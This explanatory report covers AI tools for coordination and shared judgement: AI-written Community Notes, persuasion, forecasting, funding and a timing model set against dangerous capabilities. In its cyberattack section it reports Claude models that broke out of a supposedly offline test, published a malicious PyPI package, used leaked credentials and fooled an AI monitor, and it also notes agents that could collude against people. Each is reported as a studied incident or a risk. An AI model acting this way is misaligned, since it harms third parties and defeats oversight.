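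X has let AI systems propose Community Notes since September 2025, but human contributors still decide which ones appear. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI writers have helped raise the number of notes shown publicly each day by 86%. In June 2026, one AI writer produced 52% of the notes shown while using only 22% of contributors' ratings. Miller and colleagues work for the company that runs both X and this writer. They also cite outside research that found a note cut later reposts of a misleading post by 46%.

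Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer for three months and compared 1,614 of its notes with 1,332 human notes. On a scale from 0 to 1, neutral and left-leaning raters scored the AI notes about 0.1 higher than the human notes, while right-leaning raters scored them about 0.01 higher. 13% of the AI notes reached the public, compared with 18% of the human notes. This comparison is unfair because the AI writer had to wait for users to flag a post, so its notes usually arrived later and collected fewer ratings.

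X has since combined the two approaches. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes a system that X introduced in February, in which its chatbot, Grok, drafts a note and contributors suggest improvements.

In *d/acc*, Buterin blames centralised judgement for the World Health Organization's failure to acknowledge for years that Covid was airborne. Community Notes and prediction markets spread judgement among many people instead of relying on a single official source, and he considers both useful even when some participants are hostile. AI writers complicate this case for Community Notes because one company's writer now supplies about half of the notes people see, although anyone can inspect the algorithm and the main AI writer's code, and contributors keep the final say.

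A note-rating system for rival states would be harder to protect from manipulation. A government could tell thousands of people how to rate, and might have them rate like moderates until an important note came up. Agreement between opponents also suggests that a note is accurate but doesn't prove it, since two governments could both find it convenient to approve a false statement.

### Persuasion

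AI systems that explain evidence well can also make false claims convincing. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested the persuasiveness of 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people. Training models to persuade increased their persuasiveness by up to 51%, and changing their instructions increased it by up to 27%. These methods worked by getting the models to use more information in their arguments, but they also made the models' claims less accurate. A minister who finds a detailed AI briefing convincing should therefore be careful about treating that as evidence that it is right.

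Finnveden wants AI to be much better at persuading people of true things than of false ones. He cites an earlier test in which models had this advantage. But developers may improve persuasion faster than accuracy, because it is easier to measure whether an AI has changed someone's mind than whether it has led them to the truth.

Some tools favour truth more than others. Forecasting is promising because people can eventually check the answers against events, whether or not anyone found the reasoning persuasive. Finnveden also supports methods that break an argument into parts people can check, and experiments on which kinds of argument lead people to correct conclusions. He suggests testing these methods by instructing some AI systems to mislead people as subtly as possible and seeing whether people notice.

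It is uncertain how much better AI can get at forecasting or persuasion. The researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predict that it will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think human performance is already near the limit in both areas. Alexander treats forecasting as a test of this view, and would worry more about superhuman persuasion if AI forecasters became much better than the best humans.

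### Believing a rival's model

Suppose an American model estimates a 40% chance that an AI race will end in disaster. Chinese officials may suspect that its developers tuned it to frighten China into slowing down. American officials would have the same reason to distrust a Chinese model.

A track record could help, because China could ask the American model hundreds of questions, wait for the outcomes and score the answers without needing to understand how the model works. But the model could answer routine questions honestly and still mislead on the few that matter most. A record also takes time to build, because a one-year forecast takes a year to score however capable the model is. Testing models on past events is quicker, but the Metaculus review warns that information about the outcomes often leaks into such tests. Both problems are good reasons to start collecting forecasts early.

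If the developer published the model's weights, the other state could run it on its own computers and test it on questions the developer never saw. It could also change the model's sources to see how much the answers depended on them. These tests might still miss a hidden bias, as with the AI auditor. Publishing the weights would also give the developer's rival a capable model, and the developer might be unwilling to share its best one.

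The two states could instead run a forecaster jointly. They would choose the model, approve its sources and guard the computers together, as in the neutral data centre proposed for verification. Both would see each answer at the same time, which would help make it common knowledge. But they would first have to agree on a model and on what to ask it, and either state could block questions that might embarrass it.

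States could avoid much of this negotiation by using separate models, since each would only have to trust its own. Finnveden suggests that groups with different political affiliations train their own truth-seeking AI systems and see whether the answers converge, which could also work for states. Preseen's and FutureSearch's systems gave similar answers to Alexander's question about colds (8.8% and 7%), and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%.

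Agreement between models is weaker evidence if they share the same faults. Two models that each have a hypothetical 10% chance of badly misjudging a question will both misjudge it 1% of the time if their errors are independent, but that figure could be close to 10% if their errors come from the same training data. Human and AI forecasters made the same mistake in the forecasts of AI progress, which shows that this is a real problem. Some builders of AI forecasters already combine models from different companies, partly because those models' errors are less alike.

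Each state would also have to report its model's forecast honestly. The states could exchange cryptographic commitments before revealing their forecasts, so that neither could change its forecast after seeing the other's. But a state that wanted its rival to slow down could still commit to an exaggerated forecast.

Officials from both sides could also make forecasts together, using the models as advisers. Harford cites research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues, who found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation. Harford worries that people who simply get a number from a machine will miss the thinking that makes forecasting valuable.

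Finnveden argues that people may be more willing to invest in a new method while they still expect it to support their beliefs. Once they learn that it contradicts those beliefs, they may oppose it. Rivals might therefore find it easier to agree on a forecasting system before they know its forecasts.

Alexander's experience shows how hard an unwelcome answer can be to accept. He asked the two AI forecasters how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty to slow AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. FutureSearch's system gave 1% and Preseen's gave 2.2%. People in his movement were putting money and effort into such a treaty, and he decided the question was probably not one that AI forecasters handle well. He may be right, given the forecasters' record on AI progress, but a government could use the same argument to dismiss any forecast it disliked.

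## Ways to speed up a tool, and whether the push makes a difference

Anyone who wants a coordination tool sooner has to work out what is delaying it. Forethought describes four ways to speed up a tool: supplying task data and evaluations, improving the software around existing models, securing computing power, and removing obstacles unrelated to AI, such as distrust or unclear legal standing.

Removing an obstacle early brings a tool into use sooner only if that obstacle would otherwise be the last one left. Suppose an AI auditor for treaties needs a capable model, secure hardware and permission from both governments, and that these would be ready in months 12, 20 and 30 (invented figures). Getting permission three months early would bring the auditor into use in month 27, but finishing the hardware three months early would still leave it unused until month 30.

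### Four methods of acceleration

Developers can improve an AI system quickly if a computer can score its attempts. The Go program AlphaGo learned this way, by playing against itself. Negotiation is harder to score because nobody knows what the best possible treaty would have been. Forethought therefore suggests building benchmarks for negotiation tools.

*Scaling Trust*, a programme plan from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), sketches a test in which two AI agents each get a formula that says how much they value any deal, based on the same list of terms. The agent being tested must make the best deal it can using fewer than a tenth as many tokens (word fragments) as there are terms. With 1,000 terms, it would have fewer than 100 tokens, so it could not go through them one by one and would have to find out which mattered most. The organisers know both formulas, so they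 can calculate how good the deal was.

Real governments have no such formulas. 80,000 Hours also suggests collecting data on past mistakes in negotiation, but governments keep many of the relevant records secret. Human judgements are expensive to collect too. Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* discusses an existing set of arguments rated by thoughtful people, and estimates that training AI to reason well about strategy and philosophy would probably take dozens of times more ratings.

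The second method is to improve a model after its main training, either by training it further or by adding scaffolding, which is software that guides it through a task, such as the research routine around an AI forecaster. A negotiating delegate might benefit from scaffolding that records its principal's priorities and makes it ask before conceding any of them. The next generation of models may not need this help. Forethought thinks the improvement can still be worthwhile if it comes at a critical time or if the better tool produces useful training data.

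Computing power will matter more as AI systems do more of the research. A company could set thousands of AI agents to attack a design for network taps and fix the flaws they find, but those agents would compete for chips with paying customers and with work on the next model. Forethought wants supporters to win over company leaders and governments before they have to decide how to allocate those chips.

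Forethought's most detailed plan of this kind is for AI research on large strategic questions rather than for coordination tools. It proposes agreeing in advance to rent computing power, arranging priority access to new models and being ready to spend well over $100 million on running them. Forethought thinks these steps, together with better data, scaffolding and trained managers, could make such research available three to six months sooner. Builders of coordination tools could copy the plan if they had the money.

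Removing non-AI obstacles shortens the adoption lag, the time between when a tool works and when institutions rely on it. 80,000 Hours gives the example of mRNA vaccines. Researchers had proved the underlying technology by the mid-2000s, but the Covid vaccines arrived only in late 2020, almost a year into the pandemic.

An AI arbitrator could face a similar delay. Two companies might want it to settle disputes about a safety agreement, but its rulings would be of little use if no court would enforce them. Lawyers could draft a standard clause now and test it in court, using a weaker model on a minor dispute, so that companies would know whether the clause was enforceable by the time a better model arrived. Builders could also run the arbitrator alongside human ones to establish a track record, and design an interface that busy officials would use. ARIA's plan leaves some of this work to others.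 It excludes devices that make commitments binding and the question of whether an AI agent should be a legal entity.

### What builders can do alone

Forethought argues for speeding up good tools instead of slowing down dangerous ones, partly because one team can build a tool without anyone else's consent. The market also tends to undo attempts at delay. If campaigners persuade one investor to avoid a profitable but risky product, Forethought expects others to invest instead.

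Acting alone achieves less with coordination tools than with something like an air filter, which protects its owner whatever the neighbours do. One team can publish a benchmark or build a prototype. But a tool that audits treaty compliance is useless until two rival governments give it access, and only an AI company can decide to give a project a large share of its chips. Improving data and scaffolding requires the least consent from others, and getting computing power and legal standing requires the most.

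### Whether the tools would arrive anyway

AI companies are already spending billions on models that reason well, and a good negotiation tool should find buyers. A charity that builds one may therefore just displace someone else's work. If it releases a free negotiation app and a start-up drops its plans for a similar one, people get an app that is not much better, and not much sooner, than they would have otherwise.

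Forethought accepts that this can happen, and doubts that anyone could bring an important application forward by decades. But it argues that the market might take a year or two to compensate, and that a successful demonstration could attract investors who would otherwise have stayed away. 80,000 Hours thinks a project can help even if a competitor overtakes it, because the knowledge and investment it leaves behind may bring later tools forward. It also warns that if we wait for the market, the tools could arrive only after artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people), which might be too late.

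Later models could also make the work obsolete, as deep learning did with earlier translation software. Forethought suggests aiming for gains in the near future, which is easier to predict, and favouring work that outlasts any one model. A good dataset is more likely to stay useful than scaffolding written for a particular system.

The remaining objection to starting now is that AI will soon be able to do the work much faster. Suppose ten people could build a negotiation benchmark in a year, while an AI system available in 18 months could build it in a week. Starting now would produce the benchmark about six months sooner. If that AI system were only ten months away, starting now would gain nothing. This objection has probably become stronger since Forethought replied to it in March 2025, because AI systems now do more of the work on their successors.

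Forethought recommends choosing work that AI will take over slowly, including work that needs human input. For coordination tools, that could mean arranging access to data centres, installing equipment and earning officials' trust. Although builders can't do it alone, removing non-AI obstacles therefore seems to hold up best against all three objections. Few companies would pay to negotiate a treaty clause that allows AI inspectors, and the clause would be useful whichever model did the inspecting.

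### Which tools the market neglects

How much a deliberate effort can speed up a tool depends largely on who else would pay for it. Forethought's low estimate, a gain of weeks or months, applies mainly to the most obviously profitable applications. It thinks a gain of many months or even years may be possible for applications that have little commercial appeal, are hard to envision or face other constraints.

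| Tool | Likely customers | Commercial incentive | What the market may neglect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group facilitation | Companies and public bodies | Strong | Use by whole societies |
| Business negotiation and arbitration | Companies | Strong | Legal standing |
| Forecasting | Traders and businesses | Strong in finance | Predicting the effects of a treaty |
| Fact-checking | Online platforms | Mixed | Checks that rival states would both accept |
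| Confidential monitoring | Auditors and investors at first | Weak | Protection against hostile states |
| Diplomatic mediation | A few governments | Weak | Proof of neutrality |

Large companies are already interested in facilitation. *Facilitation in the AI Era* (Beacock and Saltz, 2025) sets out a facilitation technology roadmap that Google's Jigsaw unit developed with 22 facilitators. Forecasting tools have obvious uses in financial trading, but 80,000 Hours sees much less commercial pressure to predict other things.

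Confidential monitoring is harder to sell. It may need a large investment before it works, and many of its benefits would go to people who paid nothing for it. Diplomatic mediation has few possible customers, and they rarely negotiate anything on the scale of an AI treaty.

Business demand can still help these neglected tools. Chipmakers already sell confidential computing to protect commercial secrets, and a treaty monitor could build on it. A small team would probably do best to leave the components businesses want to industry and work on what only governments need, such as defences against a rival's intelligence agency.

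### What three months are worth

A simple calculation shows how much a modest gain could matter. Suppose two governments will hold one decisive round of talks, which is equally likely to begin in any of the next 36 months. Extra effort would make a negotiation tool ready at the start of month 20 instead of month 23.

The effort matters only if the talks begin in month 20, 21 or 22, because any earlier the tool isn't ready even with the effort, and any later it is ready without it. The chance of that is 3/36, or about 8%.

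Having the tool doesn't guarantee a better result. If it would turn failure into success one time in five, speeding it up would have a 3/36 × 1/5, or about 1.7%, chance of making the talks succeed when they would otherwise have failed. That could be worth the effort if the talks might prevent a catastrophe, but supporters should compare it with what the same people could achieve elsewhere.

The calculation also shows why it may be better to work on neglected tools. Bringing a popular facilitation app forward by one month would have about a 3% chance of mattering. Bringing a monitoring tool forward by a year would have a 33% chance, as long as the tool still arrived within the 36 months.

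The 8% figure depends heavily on the assumption that every month is equally likely. If supporters knew that the talks would begin within a particular 12 months and the three months they gained fell in that period, the chance would rise to 25%. If the tool would arrive after month 36 even with the extra effort, the chance would be zero. A working verification tool might also persuade governments to start talking, in which case the calculation understates its value because it treats the date of the talks as fixed.

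### Whether the work hastens dangerous AI

Some people who worry about AI object to anything that might speed it up. Forethought thinks negotiation tools are peripheral to AI progress and expects their net effect on its pace to be very small. The tools might speed up progress by adding to the hype that attracts investment, or slow it down by drawing talented people away from other AI work.

Forethought is more cautious about tools that automate research, because progress in automating one field could help to automate another. For these tools, it would compare the benefit of having the tool earlier with the preparation lost if advanced AI also came earlier. With invented numbers, suppose an early tool reduces the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, and each day of lost preparation raises it by 0.01 percentage points. The tool would be worth building only if it brought advanced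 AI forward by less than ten days.

80,000 Hours also considers the contribution to hype very small next to the billions that companies already spend. It recommends choosing safer applications, such as fact-checking, over those that rely on strategic planning or persuasion. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, considered in its *Request for Proposals* whether its grants for AI forecasting and reasoning tools might generate useful training data or encourage developers to chase benchmark scores. It judged the net effect more likely to be positive, partly because the sums were modest, and it tried to exclude work that could make AI more agentic or deceptive.

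These replies are more convincing about the overall pace of AI than about particular skills. A benchmark that rewards good bargaining may also reward reading an opponent's weaknesses and hiding one's own, and once it is public, any developer can train on it. Similarly, ARIA acknowledges in its plan that AI agents could learn cryptography and use it to collude against people.

### How many people should work on this

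In 2025, Forethought recommended that perhaps 30% of people working on existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) focus on speeding up helpful AI applications. It thought the share could easily exceed half by the time these applications became very important. 80,000 Hours wants only "a few hundred" more people to work on AI for better decision making at this stage.

Forethought's recommended 30% includes people who automate AI safety research or build screening systems for dangerous pathogens, while the 80,000 Hours figure covers only epistemic and coordination tools. In a hypothetical field of 3,000 people, Forethought's share would be 900. If a third of those 900 worked on epistemic and coordination tools, that would be 300 people, about the number 80,000 Hours suggests.

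80,000 Hours and Forethought disagree about how ready the field is to grow. 80,000 Hours calls it immature and is unsure which projects will help. It expects some to achieve very little and some to do harm, and it sees few existing jobs, so newcomers may have to start their own projects. Forethought emphasises how much there is to gain from directing the growing amount of work that AI can do. It also thinks newcomers to the field can work in parallel, whereas people trying to influence politics often compete for access to a few decision makers.

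80,000 Hours says it may be underrating the area. But its guide draws extensively on Forethought's article, so its enthusiasm is not fully independent support. Forethought lists eight concrete projects roughly in order of how excited it is about them, with tools for collective epistemics fifth and coordination tools sixth. Some of its staff disagree with the order.

### Who pays for the tools

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £49.8 million on tools that let AI agents deal with each other securely while respecting their users' preferences, which appears to be the largest budget announced for this kind of work. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists grants of £100,000 to £3 million for projects lasting 3 to 18 months.

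ARIA also offered up to £10 million to build a test arena, according to Innovate UK Business Connect. In the arena, AI agents will run organisations that trade, make payments and sell real products, and the best teams will share ARIA's multi-million-pound prize pool. Amodo, which is also piloting verification equipment, is one of the builders.

ARIA argues that no single AI lab or profit-making company could run a neutral testing ground like this, which is a good reason to think its money makes a difference. But ARIA also predicts that successful work will probably create value quickly, so companies might eventually have built some of the tools themselves. ARIA has also moved the arena's planned launch from the third quarter of 2026 to early 2027, a delay at least as long as the three months gained in the earlier calculation.

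Philanthropic money is scarcer and less dependable. Coefficient Giving planned to spend about $8–10 million on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $1 million. In February 2026, less than three weeks after applications closed, it announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund and expected to support fewer projects than planned.

The Future of Life Foundation (FLF) paid people to try out ideas through its 2025 *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning*, which offered stipends of $25,000 to $50,000 for 12 weeks of work on coordination and epistemic tools. According to a comment on Forethought's newsletter, several of the projects have continued, some with FLF's support, but further fellowships are uncertain.

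In 2026, FLF held a competition for ways of using AI to investigate disputed questions, including the origins of Covid. Six earlier statistical analyses of the same Covid evidence had given answers spanning 23 orders of magnitude. By October, FLF had awarded more than $200,000 and said it was still investing in the area.

Private investors have supported the broader d/acc programme. *Introducing def/acc at EF* (Clifford, 2024) announced that the investment firm Entrepreneurs First would run a course for founders of defensive technology companies. The firm offered $125,000 for 8% of each company it backed, plus another $125,000 that would convert into shares later. Clifford's interests included tools to preserve a shared sense of reality, pandemic detection and cyber defence, so only part of this money could have gone to coordination tools.

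Other programmes train researchers or support early prototypes. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (2026) names 14 fellows chosen from 240 applications, 35% more than the year before. Cosmos Institute's *AI x Truth-Seeking Grant Winners* describes a second group of grants, run with the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, for AI tools that support truth-seeking. Foresight Institute's *Coordination and accountability* invites proposals on how AI systems can work with each other and with people without giving all the power to one model, company or government.

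Most of these funders support research on AI agents, tools for weighing evidence or general defensive technology. Few directly fund a mediator or auditor that two rival governments would both accept, which is what the market is most likely to neglect. The pilots at Amodo and Lucid Computing come closer, but they test whether equipment can check what chips are doing, and someone would still have to persuade governments to install it.

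## Whether the tools can arrive before dangerous capabilities

AI can already carry out serious cyberattacks, so it is too late for coordination tools to arrive before that capability. The tools could still arrive before worse dangers, but probably only if people start securing them, and preparing institutions to use them, before the necessary AI exists.

### A simple timing model

A tool that depends on AI becomes usable in three steps. Developers produce a model that can do the job, engineers make the tool secure against cheating and theft (hardening), and institutions start to rely on it (adoption). If a capable model first exists in month *M*, hardening takes *H* months, and adoption takes *A* months, the tool is usable in month *M* + *H* + *A*. The tool arrives in time if that month is before *D*, the month when the danger appears.

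Suppose, with invented numbers, that capable models exist in month 6, hardening takes 12 months, adoption takes 18, and the danger appears in month 30. The table also shows what happens if early preparation halves both lags, or if AI progresses twice as fast while the lags stay the same.

| Case | Models able | Hardening | Adoption | Tool usable | Danger appears | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
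| Expected pace, no preparation | Month 6 | 12 months | 18 months | Month 36 | Month 30 | 6 months late |
| Expected pace, early preparation | Month 6 | 6 months | 9 months | Month 21 | Month 30 | 9 months early |
| Double pace, no preparation | Month 3 | 12 months | 18 months | Month 33 | Month 15 | 18 months late |
| Double pace, early preparation | Month 3 | 6 months | 9 months | Month 18 | Month 15 | 3 months late |

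Doubling the pace of AI progress brings dangerous capabilities forward by 15 months but the coordination tool by only 3, because most of the tool's delay comes from human work. In such cases, waiting for better AI doesn't help much.

The tool arrives in time if the total lag, *H* + *A*, is less than *D* − *M*, the time between the capable model and the danger. That gap is 24 months at the expected pace, and 24/*s* months if AI progresses *s* times as fast. With preparation, the lags total 15 months, so the tool arrives in time if *s* is below 1.6. Without preparation, they total 30 months, so it arrives in time only if AI progresses at less than four-fifths of the expected pace.

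AI might shorten some of the lags, for example by finding security flaws in a tool, but it can't make two governments trust a treaty clause that it drafts in minutes. Suppose it halves the hardening time in both double-pace cases. The prepared tool then arrives in month 15, at the same time as the danger, but the unprepared one still arrives 12 months later because it spends 18 months waiting for adoption.

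The steps can also overlap. If institutions begin adopting the tool while engineers are still hardening it, the unprepared tool is usable in month 24 at the expected pace, which is early enough. At double that pace, it is usable in month 21, which is still six months late. Simple equipment, such as a device that copies network traffic, can be built before a capable model exists.

Nobody knows when a danger will appear, so a tool that looks late may still be worth building. Suppose the danger is equally likely to appear at any time from month 18 to month 42, which keeps the average at month 30. A tool usable in month 36 then has a 25% chance of arriving before the danger, and one usable in month 21 has an 87.5% chance.

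Some economists have argued for going faster. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, describes a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner in which faster growth can make the world safer overall. Growth raises the risk in each year, but a richer society spends more on safety and so gets through the dangerous period sooner. In the timing model, speeding everything up together also helps, since halving every number in the first row of the table would cut the time without protection from six months to three. But if only AI speeds up, that time triples to 18 months.

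Assuming that AI becomes dangerous on a single date is also a simplification. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe a gap between what AI can do and society's ability to control it, which widens whenever the first grows faster than the second. They caution that there is no agreed way to measure either, and that a gap can be unsafe even when it isn't widening. On this view, a coordination tool that arrives late can still help by narrowing the gap.

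### Cyberattacks

AI's hacking ability has improved quickly this year. In April, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that a model had, for the first time, completed AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder tests. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved the hardest test in every completed run. The simulated network in that test had stronger security, and AISI had not deliberately left a way in. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed the same test every time.

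AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the public versions may be much less dangerous. But GPT-6.2 Astra needed no human help and took just over five hours, and the speed of progress surprised AISI, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The two results came about eight months apart. An institution that began an 18-month adoption process in April would be less than halfway through.

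In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic describes four incidents in which its Claude models also broke into real systems during security tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials that one of them leaked to get into a security company's database. These models also ran without their usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

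Criminals and states are using less advanced AI tools. In June, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned that AI would transform cyberattack and defence within months rather than years. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that, at the beginning of November, experts had not yet seen a rise in attacks to match the surge in newly discovered software flaws. Three weeks later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

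*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the NCSC had seen. Much of the present harm therefore comes from slow adoption of defences that already exist. The attackers' tools were also easy to detect, though that may change.

Defenders also can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can, the NCSC's Dave Chismon warns in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). Builders of coordination tools will have the same difficulty. A neutral data centre or an AI mediator must withstand the attackers who exist when it goes into use, so if attackers improve during the 12 months of hardening, the engineers may need longer.

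The Claude incidents suggest another reason hardening could be slow. In its sketches of coordination tools, Forethought suggests that builders of AI auditors start with a system that tries to tell real environments from counterfeit ones, since an inspected party might fabricate its records. Mythos 5 did badly at a similar task. It kept describing the real internet as a simulation despite strong evidence that it was real, and Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing its task. The same reasoning fooled one of Anthropic's new AI monitors, which reviewed the record and would have missed the incident.

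Newer models did better, but not well enough to serve as arms inspectors. In a simulated version of one test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's pre-release checks had not revealed how serious the problem was.

### Biological weapons and automated AI research

It is harder to say when AI will make biological weapons much easier to produce. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists biological misuse among seven kinds of harmful activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. This shows that some people are trying to misuse AI this way, but not that a model would have enabled them to make a weapon.

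Clancy cites research by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who argued that the main obstacle to biological weapons has been the difficulty of laboratory work rather than a shortage of materials. AI could lower this barrier by acting as a tutor. But some laboratory skills are not written down, so a model trained on text may not be able to teach them.

Forecasters disagree widely about engineered pandemics. Clancy uses predictions from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, in which participants estimated the chance of a genetically engineered pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity within five years.

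| Group | Chance by the end of 2030 | Chance by the end of 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.25% | 1.5% |
| Subject experts | 1.22% | 8% |

These forecasts predate today's models, but they show how much the estimated added risk from a late tool depends on whose forecasts one accepts. Between 2030 and 2050, the experts' figures imply a risk of roughly 0.34 percentage points a year, and the superforecasters' about 0.06. If confidential monitoring of laboratories could remove all of that risk, which is very optimistic, a two-year delay would add about 0.7 percentage points of risk on the experts' figures and about 0.1 on the superforecasters'.

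Automated AI research differs from the other dangers because it changes when they all arrive. It already seems to be having some effect, since Amodei attributes much of the acceleration since the summer to AI systems helping to build their successors. If AI progress doubled in speed from month 12 in the first row of the timing table, the remaining 18 months of progress would take 9, and the danger would appear in month 21 instead of month 30. The prepared tool would arrive that same month, and the unprepared one would be 15 months late. If progress tripled in speed, even the prepared tool would be three months late.

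A plan that seems to leave enough time at today's pace could therefore fail when it is too late to start preparing. This is a good reason to do the slow human work first, even if the danger still seems distant.

### Post-quantum cryptography

Post-quantum cryptography is a protection developed before the danger arrived, and Sandberg uses it as an example of differential technology development. Much of today's encryption depends on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a reasonable time but large quantum computers could. Cryptographers have already designed replacements, although no one has built a quantum computer large enough to make them necessary.

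The US standards agency, NIST, has published several post-quantum standards. The security of two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, depends on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In November 2026, Anthropic released mathematical results about lattices, including a new way for a quantum computer to attack some of these problems.

The attack doesn't break either standard. According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), it would take vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which were already far beyond practical reach. The group explains that the result matters because, if engineers strengthened the two standards by making their keys larger in a certain way, the computation a quantum computer would need to break the standards would grow much more slowly than cryptographers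 had believed.

An attack can be better in theory but worse in practice. As a made-up example, suppose an old attack takes 2ⁿ steps for a key of size *n*, and a new one takes 2 to the power of (log₂ *n*)³. At size 512, the old attack takes 2⁵¹² steps and the new one takes 2⁷²⁹, so the new attack is no help. At size 4,096, the old attack takes 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ steps and the new one only 2¹⁷²⁸.

Some of Anthropic's other results were reassuring. The company found no better way to attack any mainstream lattice system with an ordinary computer, and strengthened the theoretical case for systems that use less structured lattices. NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it had assessed the findings and remained confident in its standards. CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack soon but still recommends moving to post-quantum cryptography, because a quantum computer could break the existing systems far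 more easily.

Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced on 5 December that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public, were unrelated to the lattice results and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Cryptographers had prepared those standards for quantum computers, but the standards also turned out to be the remedy for the weaknesses that AI had found.

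This is a success for early preparation, because inventing and testing new encryption after the discovery would have taken much longer. But a published standard protects only those who have implemented it. *Days after Anthropic's cryptography breakthrough* (Shao, 2026) reported that on 2 December the US National Security Agency urged operators of national security systems to upgrade faster. Even Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to take several more years to finish moving their own systems, though they now aim to finish in the first half of 2027.

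The new schedule suggests that a visible danger can shorten adoption from years to months, at least for rich technology companies that control their own systems. Coordination tools are unlikely to spread this easily, because verification requires the consent of the party being inspected, whereas a company can replace its encryption without asking a rival. A frightening incident might make governments more willing to agree, but it could also make them more suspicious of each other.

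Two more of CIRG's suggestions apply to verification equipment, which also relies on cryptography. CIRG encourages combining methods based on different mathematics, so that one discovery doesn't defeat the whole system, and recommends designs that let engineers replace a broken method quickly. Both precautions are much easier to include at the start than to add after governments have installed the equipment in hundreds of data centres.

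### Slowing the dangerous side

Some critics think AI is moving too fast for any strategy that only builds helpful technology. In *d/acc*, Buterin calls this the most compelling argument against his original essay. He says these critics expect human-level AI in about three years and superintelligence three years after that. If they are right, speeding up good technology is not enough, and governments must also slow bad technology with rules that may upset powerful people.

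Buterin wrote this in January 2025, so the critics' first three years would end in early 2028. An 18-month adoption process that began today would finish some months after that.

He concedes that his original essay offered no specific way to slow dangerous AI. He would start with legal liability, including for the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks, because that would encourage everyone to improve their security. If he became convinced that something stronger than liability was necessary, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical time. He thinks a year of emergency effort could "easily be worth a hundred years of work" done in complacency.

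One version of this pause would use the chip described earlier, which stops working unless three international bodies sign a permission every week. The scheme would cover industrial equipment but not consumer computers. The same signatures would apply to every covered machine, so nobody could keep one running without keeping them all running. Buterin considers this important because he thinks armed forces are the most likely to cause a disaster with superintelligence, and governments usually exempt them from safety rules.

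In the timing model, a pause helps only if it starts after the capable model exists and before the danger appears. An earlier pause delays the tool as well as the danger. In the double-pace case without preparation, the tool is 18 months late, so a well-timed two-year pause would be long enough but a one-year pause would not. With preparation, a pause of just over three months would be enough. Engineers would also have much less computing power during the pause, which could slow the hardening of any tool that uses AI.

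Better algorithms would gradually undo the cut. If they reduced the computing power needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, the rate imagined earlier, they would offset a 90% cut in about two years and a 99% cut in about four. Progress would probably be slower during a pause, because researchers need computing power for their experiments. Buterin calls the pause a stopgap. He thinks a laptop will probably be able to do in five years what a supercomputer can do today, so people would have to use the pause to build lasting defences.

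A more selective approach would delay dangerous capabilities without delaying the tools. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* proposes limiting only the most dangerous capabilities while paying for helpful ones. An international project could award prizes, build the helpful systems itself or promise in advance to buy access to AI that meets a set standard.

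In a 1955 essay that Clancy quotes, the mathematician John von Neumann argued that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that any separation between them would probably disappear within a decade. This is a serious problem for AI, since a model that can find suspicious work in a laboratory's records may also be able to do that work. But Clancy replies that several years of differential development could be quite valuable if AI is about to transform society, and in the timing model even a few months can be enough.

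### Speed limits in theory

The economics paper *Technology Speed Limits* models how a regulator should slow a technology whose dangers are uncertain. In the model, a developer decides how far to scale up the technology and can't reverse the decision. Scaling up reveals some of the technology's effects, and others become clear only with time. The developer may know more than the regulator, and may gain more from success, or suffer less from failure, than society does.

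The recommended policy caps how far the developer may scale the technology by each date. The regulator bases the cap on how fast it would scale the technology if it were in control, and revises the cap as it learns more. The developer pays nothing if it stays below the cap and faces an unlimited penalty if it exceeds it.

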